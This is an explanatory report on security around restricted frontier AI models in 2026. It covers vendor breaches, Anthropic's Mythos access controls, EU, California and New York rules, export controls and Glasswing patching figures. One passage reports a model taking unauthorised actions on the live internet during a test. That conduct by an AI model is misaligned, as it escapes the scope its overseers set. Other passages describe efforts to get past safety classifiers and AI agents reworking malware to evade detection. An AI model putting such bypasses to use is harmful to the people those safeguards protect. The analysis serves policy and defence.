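The published practices cover containing the model. They do not set terms for staff screening, audits, deadlines for reporting breaches or subcontractors, though Anthropic's private contracts may. On 31 August, Anthropic was still preparing similar practices for partners who use Claude Mythos 5, which also runs without cyber safeguards.

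### Certificates and tests of the environment

Many companies choose vendors partly by their security certificates and audit reports. In a SOC 2 audit, an outside auditor examines a company's security procedures. In the fuller version, the auditor also samples records to check whether staff followed those procedures over several months. David argues that neither a SOC 2 badge nor a promise of zero data retention shows a customer what a vendor holds and what else it can reach.

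Notion's experience supports this. Fireworks had promised in its contract to keep no data, according to KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026), yet Notion learned during its investigation that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used". 杨 reports that Fireworks says its model-serving system keeps nothing by default and that it has no evidence of leaked prompts or answers from that traffic. Notion's data may have been stored in another part of Fireworks' systems. Either way, Notion had relied on a promise it apparently could not verify.

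A customer can test a vendor's promise to delete data. It sends the vendor an invented conversation containing a unique phrase, waits until the conversation should have been deleted, and has someone search the vendor's storage and backups for the phrase. Audit rights are useful here because nobody can run that search from outside. Vendors have good reason not to let a customer search storage that also holds other companies' data, but they could let an independent auditor do it.

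The connection check described earlier covers only the addresses it tries, and its result can become outdated as soon as an engineer changes a setting. A certificate covers things that no automated test can check, such as whether the vendor closes the accounts of departing staff. For a restricted model, a certificate seems useful for rejecting careless vendors, but tests before each use are better evidence that a particular environment is safe.

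### One vendor, several rivals

Laboratories share vendors because few companies have the necessary skills. Mercor's breach in March put information from several competing laboratories at risk, and Fireworks' breach spread to three companies in unrelated businesses. A testing company that reuses one faulty environment could expose the unreleased models of several laboratories. Anthropic has encouraged other laboratories to review their own tests.

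Giving every laboratory its own vendor would make large failures rarer but small ones more common. Suppose each vendor has a 2 per cent chance of a serious breach in a year. If five laboratories share one vendor, there is a 2 per cent chance that all five are affected. If each uses a different vendor and the breaches are independent, the chance that all five are affected falls to about three in a billion, but the chance that at least one is affected rises to almost 10 per cent. The expected number of affected laboratories is the same in both cases.

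Sharing can still be the better choice if the shared vendor spends more on security than five small ones could. A shared vendor can also pass a warning from one laboratory to the others, but confidentiality clauses can prevent this, so they need an exception for security faults. The vendor should also keep a separate environment and separate credentials for each laboratory, which reduces the savings from sharing.

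### Tighter access and independent evaluation

Strict terms can make it harder for outsiders to check a laboratory's claims. Some tests are realistic only with internet access. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a test, and the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic still allows for such tests of unreleased models, but it wants to work out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its permitted scope. This is a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it also gives Anthropic some influence over how its own model is tested.

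Audit rights create a similar difficulty, because a laboratory with the right to inspect an evaluator's systems could see the test questions in advance and, deliberately or not, train its next model to do well on them. The contract could limit inspections to network settings and access logs, or assign them to a third company. Under Anthropic's practices, evaluators run the live monitor themselves, which avoids part of this problem.

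Anthropic stopped its internal cybersecurity tests only briefly, so for part of the pause in access it could examine its unreleased models while its outside testers could not.

Laboratories can reduce these conflicts by bringing outside evaluators into the company instead of sending the model out. Anthropic's agreement with METR in the autumn of 2026 partly does this. It gives METR access to transcripts from well beyond the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with METR's investigators. The investigators can therefore ask the people who set up the tests what they believed about the internet connection, which a transcript alone would not show. This work does not require a second company to build a secure environment.

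The prospect of outside review proved useful even before Anthropic signed the agreement, because Anthropic found the fourth incident while preparing files for METR. But the initial agreement lasts only eight weeks and can be extended only if both parties consent, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. An assessor who depends on the laboratory for continued access may hesitate to criticise it. A longer fixed term and a right to publish without the laboratory's approval would help.

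Embedded assessors are also insiders. They may see unreleased models, security weaknesses and the work of many teams, and later examine a rival laboratory. A laboratory can give them read-only access on its own computers, log what they open and require approval before they take files away. If the laboratory alone controls those logs, it can see which leads the assessors are following, so someone outside the teams under investigation should review the logs.

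## What governments require (2025 to 2026)

Laboratories decide which security terms to put in their vendor contracts, and Anthropic could drop any of its ten controls without breaking a promise. Rules in the European Union and California now limit that freedom somewhat, and a New York law will do so from January 2027. All three deal mainly with theft of model weights and much less with outsiders who use a hosted model through a vendor, which is how contractors got access to Mythos Preview.

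### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet those duties. Signing it is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers can show compliance by other means. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety and security chapter the clearest account to date of what the EU expects.

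A developer that signs must protect its models from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. The duty lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so it continues while partners use a hosted model. It does not apply to a model less capable than one anybody can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from it.

The developer must name the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and outsiders without state backing, but it decides how skilled those attackers may be. Anthropic's ASL-3 promise covers only "unsophisticated" insiders, which might satisfy this wording because some insiders are included. The developer must also explain to the AI Office, which supervises these models within the Commission, how its measures meet the goal and how far they follow guidance such as RAND's report. RAND's levels are therefore a point of comparison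 rather than a legal minimum.

An appendix lists the measures. For unreleased weights, the developer keeps a register of every device and place that holds a copy, encrypts the copies, and sets up an alert for when anyone copies them to an unmanaged device. It uses confidential computing "as appropriate". Only authorised people and programs may access the weights, and the developer reviews those permissions at least every six months. It also limits how much data can leave through the interfaces to the weights. A developer may replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same objective if it justifies the change to the AI Office.

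### Vendors and hosted use under the Code

The appendix requires background checks only on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably get, the ability to read or change unreleased weights or the systems that control access to them. About 50,000 people on Anthropic's human feedback platforms conversed with its models, and nobody has reported that they could read or change the weights. A developer could probably skip the checks on nearly all such workers and still comply with the appendix.

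The appendix also does not require developers to check their suppliers' security or the packages their software depends on. Its general measure against malicious code is regular software updates. Prompt updating exposed LiteLLM's users in March 2026. But the Code requires updates to be regular, not immediate, so a developer could wait a week before installing new releases and still comply.

Some of the general measures would help with hosted use. They include limits on account sharing, rewards for outsiders who find flaws in public endpoints, and a secure channel for third parties to report problems. The reporting channel may be more valuable than it seems, since an outside tip ended the access to Mythos Preview.

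The Code lists restricted release as an optional safety measure, in which a developer limits API access to vetted users and widens it gradually. A developer that relies on it must make it robust enough for the risk, describe its limits to the AI Office, and update its report when it has reason to think its case for safety no longer holds. This is probably the Code's most useful provision for a model like Mythos Preview. Anthropic's February Risk Report left out the contractor platforms, and a regulator with a full list of routes to the model could have asked about them.

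Under the Code, outside testers must have "appropriate" information security protocols. The Code defines "appropriate" broadly, as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. That definition would not have settled whether Anthropic or Irregular should check that a test machine was offline.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand information, examine models and order recalls. It had already sought access by agreement, and on 1 June it confirmed a deal with Anthropic to use Mythos, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

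Signatories must give the AI Office their reports without redactions, unless national security law requires redactions. Officials can therefore read the kind of caveat that Anthropic removed from the public description of its controls.

Signatories must also report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including theft of the weights, within five days of learning that the model was involved. They must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It is unclear whether this rule covers the use of a hosted model with a stolen API key. Obtaining the key arguably counts as a cyberattack, but a developer could argue that a breach that led only to a few simple websites is not serious.

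The Commission also needs staff who can judge what it reads. In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's chairs said they wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They praised the existing staff but said constant deadlines left nobody assigned to follow new developments. Inspectors need someone to do this work if they are to ask about recent attacks.

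### California and New York

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties".

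Delaney and colleagues point out that the law sets no minimum standard for the framework. A company can comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. Each broken promise risks a fine of up to $1 million, so developers have a reason to promise less. The fine is small, at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the threshold, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

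Companies' existing safety frameworks are too vague to enforce easily. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. Phrases such as "may consider" made it difficult to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company with good security but a framework with little detail would score badly.

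SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Unauthorised use of a hosted model is not a separate category, but developers would have to report a resulting catastrophe.

The law also requires a developer to publish a report on a model's risks when it "deploys" the model, which means making it available to a third party for use. Letting a bank search its own software with Mythos Preview would seem to qualify. Giving someone the model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not, so giving access to contractors who rate answers or to companies like Irregular does not trigger the requirement.

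The law does more for insiders who want to raise a concern. A large developer must give staff who manage the most serious risks an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, and must provide monthly updates on what it has done about each report. It may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general or a federal authority. These protections cover only those employees, so a vendor's contractor who notices an unsecured way into a restricted model has to rely on other laws.

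New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, report that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as its effective date.

The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats California's clause on unreleased weights and its condition of death or injury. But a developer has only 72 hours to report an incident, and fines rise to $3 million after the first violation. A privately held developer must also name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it. This could reveal an investor with influence over the company, which RAND lists as one route to the weights.

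New York had been closer to setting a real standard. In November 2025, the advocacy group ARI praised the state's RAISE Act for requiring reasonable cybersecurity protections (*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*). The amending bill repealed that version before it took effect and replaced it with duties to publish and report. The new state office that runs the scheme can still write rules, including extra reporting requirements.

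| | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased weights | Listed measures, or others that do the same job | A published plan that the developer must follow | As in California |
| Insiders | Among the attackers the developer must name; background checks for people near the weights | The plan must cover transfer by insiders | As in California |
| Vendors | Checks on contractors near the weights; testers need security protocols | No specific duty | No specific duty |
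| Hosted use | Vetted access is optional, but the developer must describe its limits | The public report lists general restrictions on use | As in California |
| Theft of weights | Report within 5 days | Report within 15 days, if it causes death or injury | Report within 72 hours, on the same condition |
| Enforcement | Information requests, access to models, recalls | Fines up to $1 million | Fines up to $1 million, then $3 million |

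### The June order on early access

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary scheme in which a developer gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The government would therefore be the first outsider to use a restricted model.

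The order sets security conditions on the government's access to a model but puts no security duty on the laboratory or its vendors. Officials using the model would have to meet "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk, which the order leaves others to write.

It also offers developers help in choosing the trusted partners who get early access. That could affect who may use a restricted model, but only if the developer agrees, because the order rules out any mandatory licence or permit. Mondaq's legal commentary *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* raises the possibility that taking part will be almost compulsory in practice, since a developer that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

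Another part of the order may widen access by directing the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. These organisations badly need help finding security flaws in their systems. But they tend to have few IT staff, and each would hold accounts and keys that someone could steal.

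### The June export controls

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government issued an export-control directive that suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), the suspension applied to Anthropic's foreign employees too, and the company responded by disabling both models for all customers.

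Shutting everyone out was probably the only quick way to comply, because neither an API key nor an ordinary access log shows an analyst's nationality. Otherwise, Anthropic would have needed every partner to check its staff's citizenship and give separate keys to those who passed.

Anthropic could withdraw the models from every customer because customers had only hosted access to them. The drawback was that partners lost a tool they used for defence, through no fault of their own.

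*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing national security concerns. Access began to return the next day, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Xinhua's report on the decision mentions no new conditions on Anthropic's security. A rule based on nationality would have been a poor defence against the failures of that spring, because it would not have stopped an American contractor with a stolen key and would have locked out foreign engineers who may have been guarding the weights.

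### The case for binding standards

Customers can read a laboratory's list of security controls, but they can't see how well it protects a model. Notion, for example, had a contract promising that Fireworks would keep no data, and that turned out to be wrong. If buyers can't tell good security from bad, a laboratory that spends more on it can't easily charge more.

Most of the harm from a stolen model would also fall on other people. Suppose a laboratory could spend $100 million a year to cut the annual chance of theft from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. If a theft would cost the laboratory $1 billion, the spending saves it an average of only $20 million a year, so it loses money. If the theft would also cost everyone else $20 billion, the same spending saves an average of $420 million a year in total. These figures are invented, but whenever outsiders bear most of the damage, the laboratory gains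 much less from security than society as a whole does, and a $1 million fine hardly narrows that gap.

A binding standard would make all laboratories pay such costs, so none would lose ground to a less careful rival. Stelling and colleagues give some reason to think this is feasible, since a company that matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Inspection matters because a company can be wrong about its own safeguards. For eleven months, Anthropic did not know that its contractor platforms ran without biological classifiers.

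### The case against

Written rules become outdated quickly. The Code's chairs suggested reviewing their chapter about every two years, but attackers got past LiteLLM's new defences in seven months. ARI makes a similar complaint about SB 53 and wants to give federal agencies the power to set and revise standards. The Code partly avoids the problem by letting developers substitute better measures, but looser wording makes violations harder to prove.

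Disclosure can also help attackers. Delaney and colleagues warn that publicly describing safeguards against insiders could guide a malicious one, and recommend sending the description to regulators in a confidential annex. Both state laws allow redactions for cybersecurity and exempt incident reports from public records requests. This is sensible, but it tells customers nothing more about a developer's security unless they trust the regulator.

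The regulator's staff then become insiders too. An office that collects unredacted reports from every laboratory holds a record of all their weaknesses, and the breach of the US government's personnel office showed that governments can fail to protect sensitive records. The Code creates more insiders by requiring developers to give outside evaluators access to the versions of marketed models with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is no riskier than one already assessed. Officials can reduce the danger by reading sensitive material on the laboratory's computers and taking away only their conclusions, but this would slow their work and let the laboratory see what interested them.

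These objections apply more to long lists of compulsory controls and central stores of secrets than to inspection. An inspector could watch a laboratory try to access each restricted model with keys that should fail, including keys from its vendors' platforms. This test would take an afternoon, and the record would need to contain only the date and the result. The test would still be useful after attackers changed their methods, unlike a rule about a particular kind of software.

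## What the restriction of Mythos bought, and for how long (April to December 2026)

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, it warned that abilities like those of Mythos Preview would soon spread, perhaps to people who would misuse them. The project was meant to let maintainers of important software find and fix flaws in their code before that happened. Restricting access to the model can therefore succeed even if the restriction is eventually breached, provided it holds while maintainers make the fixes.

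Anthropic was not required to restrict Mythos, and its *System Card* (2026) says the decision did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Partners agreed to use the model only for cybersecurity work, and in return they shared up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

### From 50 organisations to 200

In June, Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations to the original 50 or so. The new organisations were based in over 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and health care. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. Capital Brief relays a Financial Times report that NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency, Samsung and Okta were among those with access.

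Anthropic looked for organisations whose code many others depend on. It estimated that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, so one fix could protect many users who had no access to the model.

Early on, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Maintainers have patched both.

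By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Palo Alto Networks put out a release with more than five times its usual number of patches.

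Anthropic published only totals and a few examples, because details of unfixed flaws would help attackers. Outsiders therefore can't check most of the 10,000 flaws or tell how many the partners have since fixed.

### More flaws than people could fix

The open-source part of the work is easier to check. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and keeps a public dashboard of the results. Anthropic (2026) gave these figures for 2 November.

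| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to have a fix | 629 |

About one in eight of the reported flaws had a known fix, and serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. People have to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, write a report and design a patch. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and by May some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside firm checking them first, so some of those may be false alarms.

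The fixes are hard to count. VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, puts them at 217 in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), and found only 15 new ones between 8 September and 2 November. Its figure comes from Anthropic's ledger, a list of individual findings, while the dashboard counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compares the two and notes that neither includes fixes by partners such as Microsoft and Cisco to their own software.

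The larger number better measures what maintainers have done, but it isn't very encouraging either. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the dashboard showed 421 fixes in early September. Eight weeks later it showed 629, an increase of nearly four a day. At that pace, maintainers would need more than three years to clear the 4,458 reported flaws without a known fix, even if Anthropic reported no new ones. Some of those reports will turn out to be duplicates or mistakes, which would shorten the queue. Users also have to install a released patch before it protects them.

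Companies that own their code can patch it much faster than open-source maintainers can. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning tool for businesses, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. The tool ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy. In the project's first weeks, maintainers fixed 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. The speed of patching seems to have depended more on who had to write the patch than on which model found the flaw.

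The backlog could also be stolen. By the dashboard's figures, the outside firms had confirmed up to about 4,100 flaws that they had not yet reported. An insider at one of the six firms could leak some of these without using the model. Anthropic publishes only a checksum of each unreported finding, which reveals nothing about the flaw but lets outsiders verify the details later. This keeps the details out of the public list but doesn't protect the firms' own files.

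### One set of weights, two models

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, differ only in their safeguards. When a classifier detects a request to the public Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious and said they were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Anthropic gave its partners Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity classifiers.

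The public version arrived nine weeks after Anthropic announced that it would not sell Mythos Preview to the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how quickly this happened, given that Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Apart from the withdrawal of both models in June, the arrangement has lasted. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 for everyone and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners.

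A thief who copied the weights behind Fable 5 would have Mythos 5, because the classifiers are separate programs. Anthropic now has to run those weights for the general public, on many more machines and with far more outgoing text. It therefore loses one advantage of restricted release, which is that a small volume of answers lets a laboratory set a tight egress limit.

Someone who found a reliable way past the classifiers would also get much of what Mythos 5 offers, without an accomplice or a stolen key. Outsiders in a reward scheme spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal method and found none, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks preventing every such method is probably impossible and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch people using them.

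Since August, Anthropic has also let some customers use Mythos 5 without direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a customer can have the model scan its own code and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches. Because the customer can't type questions to the model, a stolen login is less useful to an attacker, though it still exposes the customer's unfixed flaws. Defenders also can't ask the model about unusual problems they need to explore.

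### How leaks add up

Arithmetic supports the view of David Lindner, the security officer who said a leak of Mythos Preview was bound to happen. If each of *n* people independently has a chance *p* of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose *p* is 1 in 10,000, an invented figure that assumes very trustworthy people. Forty organisations with 100 users each make 4,000 people, and another 150 such organisations bring the total to 19,000. The number of people in the last row is roughly the number of contractors who used Anthropic's human feedback platforms.

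| People with access | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Average number of leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 33% | 0.4 |
| 19,000 | 85% | 1.9 |
| 50,000 | More than 99% | 5 |

If better checks halved each person's chance of leaking while the programme grew from 4,000 people to 19,000, the chance of a leak would still rise from 33 to 61 per cent.

Leaks within a firm are not independent, however, because colleagues share administrators, gateways and software packages. One poisoned package can expose the whole firm. In the extreme case, all 100 people at a firm leak together or not at all. If each person's chance of leaking stays at 1 in 10,000, the chance of any leak among 190 firms drops to about 2 per cent, but a leak exposes all 100 accounts at the firm.

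The assumed leak rate could also be wrong. At that rate, 50,000 contractors would produce four or five leaks in eleven months, but only one is publicly known, the April access to Mythos Preview. Either most contractors are more reliable than the example assumes or some leaks went unnoticed.

The chance of a leak depends on how long people have access as well as on how many have it. Over the nine weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, the chance that at least one of 4,000 people would leak access would have been about 7 per cent. Anthropic may have thought that risk acceptable. But the outsiders who gained access in April did so through a vendor's contractors, and a count of partners' staff doesn't include those contractors.

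A leak also does less harm if the developer can end it, which would be impossible if the weights leaked. The 19,000 people cause 1.9 leaks a year on average. If each leak lasts 14 days, roughly as long as outsiders could use Mythos Preview in April, outsiders have access for about 27 days a year. If the developer cuts off each leak within a day, that falls to about two days.

The access tiers that Anthropic introduced in October limit how many people have access and how long a key lasts. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Glasswing members move to the highest tier, Specialized Access, which allows up to 25 approved users per organisation. If 200 members filled all their places, 5,000 people would have access, and the chance of a leak in a year would be 39 per cent at the rate used in the example. The middle tier, for companies that test defences by attacking them,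 allows 75 users and requires background checks.

The lowest tier, Defense Access, has no default limit on users. An independent researcher can apply with a government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. So six months after Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, an individual could apply for a Mythos model, though one with more safeguards.

In this tier Anthropic accepts only API keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December it plans to stop accepting long-lived keys altogether. A thief who steals a seven-day key can use it for a week at most. Expiry gives less protection against an insider, who can also pass on the next key. Customers also have to replace their keys regularly, and their programs stop if nobody has automated the replacement.

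### The argument for a delay

Anthropic says Glasswing gave defenders "a window of time" before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. That argument doesn't require the restriction to last or to keep out every outsider. Mozilla could fix 271 flaws during that window and protect everyone who updated Firefox, even though a few outsiders used the model to build websites.

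How long the restriction stays useful depends largely on how soon open-weight models, which anyone can download, catch up with Mythos. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The Decoder adds that the open models are much cheaper to run and that users can easily bypass their safeguards.

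If the lag was four to seven months, an open model of similar strength to Mythos Preview was due between early August and early November 2026. Mythos Preview may have taken longer to match, because it was an unusually large advance. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models could complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then went well above that trend. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

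The case against restriction is that it gained less time than even the shortest of these estimates. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued on 26 June that freely available models had already caught up. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had just urged organisations to prepare for faster attacks. Uren took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep such abilities from malicious users. In August, the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* offered the opinion that GLM-5.3 was as capable as Mythos 5, but gave no test results.

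Uren probably made his argument too early, since Mythos Preview had been public knowledge for less than three months and AISI's measurements put open models at least four months behind. By December his argument is much stronger, at least for the original model. Each new Mythos version starts a new window before open models catch up, but these windows get shorter as the gap narrows.

Whether a few months is enough depends on who has to do the patching. A company that can fix its own code in weeks gains much more from a four-month head start than volunteers with a queue of several years. A longer restriction would not help the volunteers unless they also got more people to write patches. In August, Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for open-source security, including patching, and in October it launched a free scanner for projects that choose to join. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in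 vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that people had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws by then.

Waiting also leaves many defenders without the tool. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities, while Glasswing had about 200 organisations. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Lindner thought small companies would find it hardest to keep up with attackers who use AI. Those companies receive patches for the software they buy, but nobody in the programme is looking for flaws in the software they wrote themselves.

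### Was the danger overstated?

In April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Altman sells competing models, but his suspicion is reasonable. Describing a model as too dangerous to sell attracts attention, and Anthropic was selling a version of Mythos nine weeks later.

VulnCheck's figures give the suspicion some support. By November it had traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of the year's total, and knew of attackers exploiting only two of them. Garrity, who compiles the figures, found that Claude rated 91.5 per cent of its findings high or critical where maintainers had also rated them, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent of the same findings. Developers of the widely used data-transfer program curl spent hours on five flaws that Mythos had "confirmed"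 and accepted only one, of low severity. They later rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner.

The number of exploited flaws is a poor measure of danger, though. Anthropic sent these flaws to the people who could fix them and kept the details from everyone else, so there would be few attacks if the programme worked. The count of catalogue entries also misses flaws that partners found and fixed quietly. The maintainers, whose ratings are the ones to trust, still rated about half of the findings as serious.

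AISI's evidence is more useful because AISI doesn't sell models. It reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. Together with Mozilla's results, this makes it hard to dismiss the danger as marketing. Anthropic's severity figures were too high, and its lead over OpenAI was small, since GPT-5.5 also broke AISI's trend. But a second company having a similar model is a reason to patch faster, which was Anthropic's original argument for Glasswing.

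### What attackers used in the meantime

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the attackers in its September case studies used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only case that involved a Fable or Mythos-class model was one of illicit distillation, which can shorten the delay by helping a rival catch up sooner.

The weaker models were enough for serious attacks. A group whose activity matches that of Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Criminals with suspected ties to ShinyHunters used AI agents to do nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

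Supporters of restriction can point out that Anthropic found no attack using Mythos in the months partners spent patching. Sceptics can answer that attackers managed well without it, and can cite Anthropic's own view that AI adds more risk by speeding up every stage of an attack than by developing new exploits. A model that finds unknown flaws is of little extra use to an attacker who already has a working password.

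The report is weak evidence for either side because it covers only misuse that Anthropic detected on its own services. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers leaves no record for Anthropic to find.

In one case, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole a company's AI keys from its software vendors and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If the key had expired after seven days, they would have had to steal a new one at least twice.
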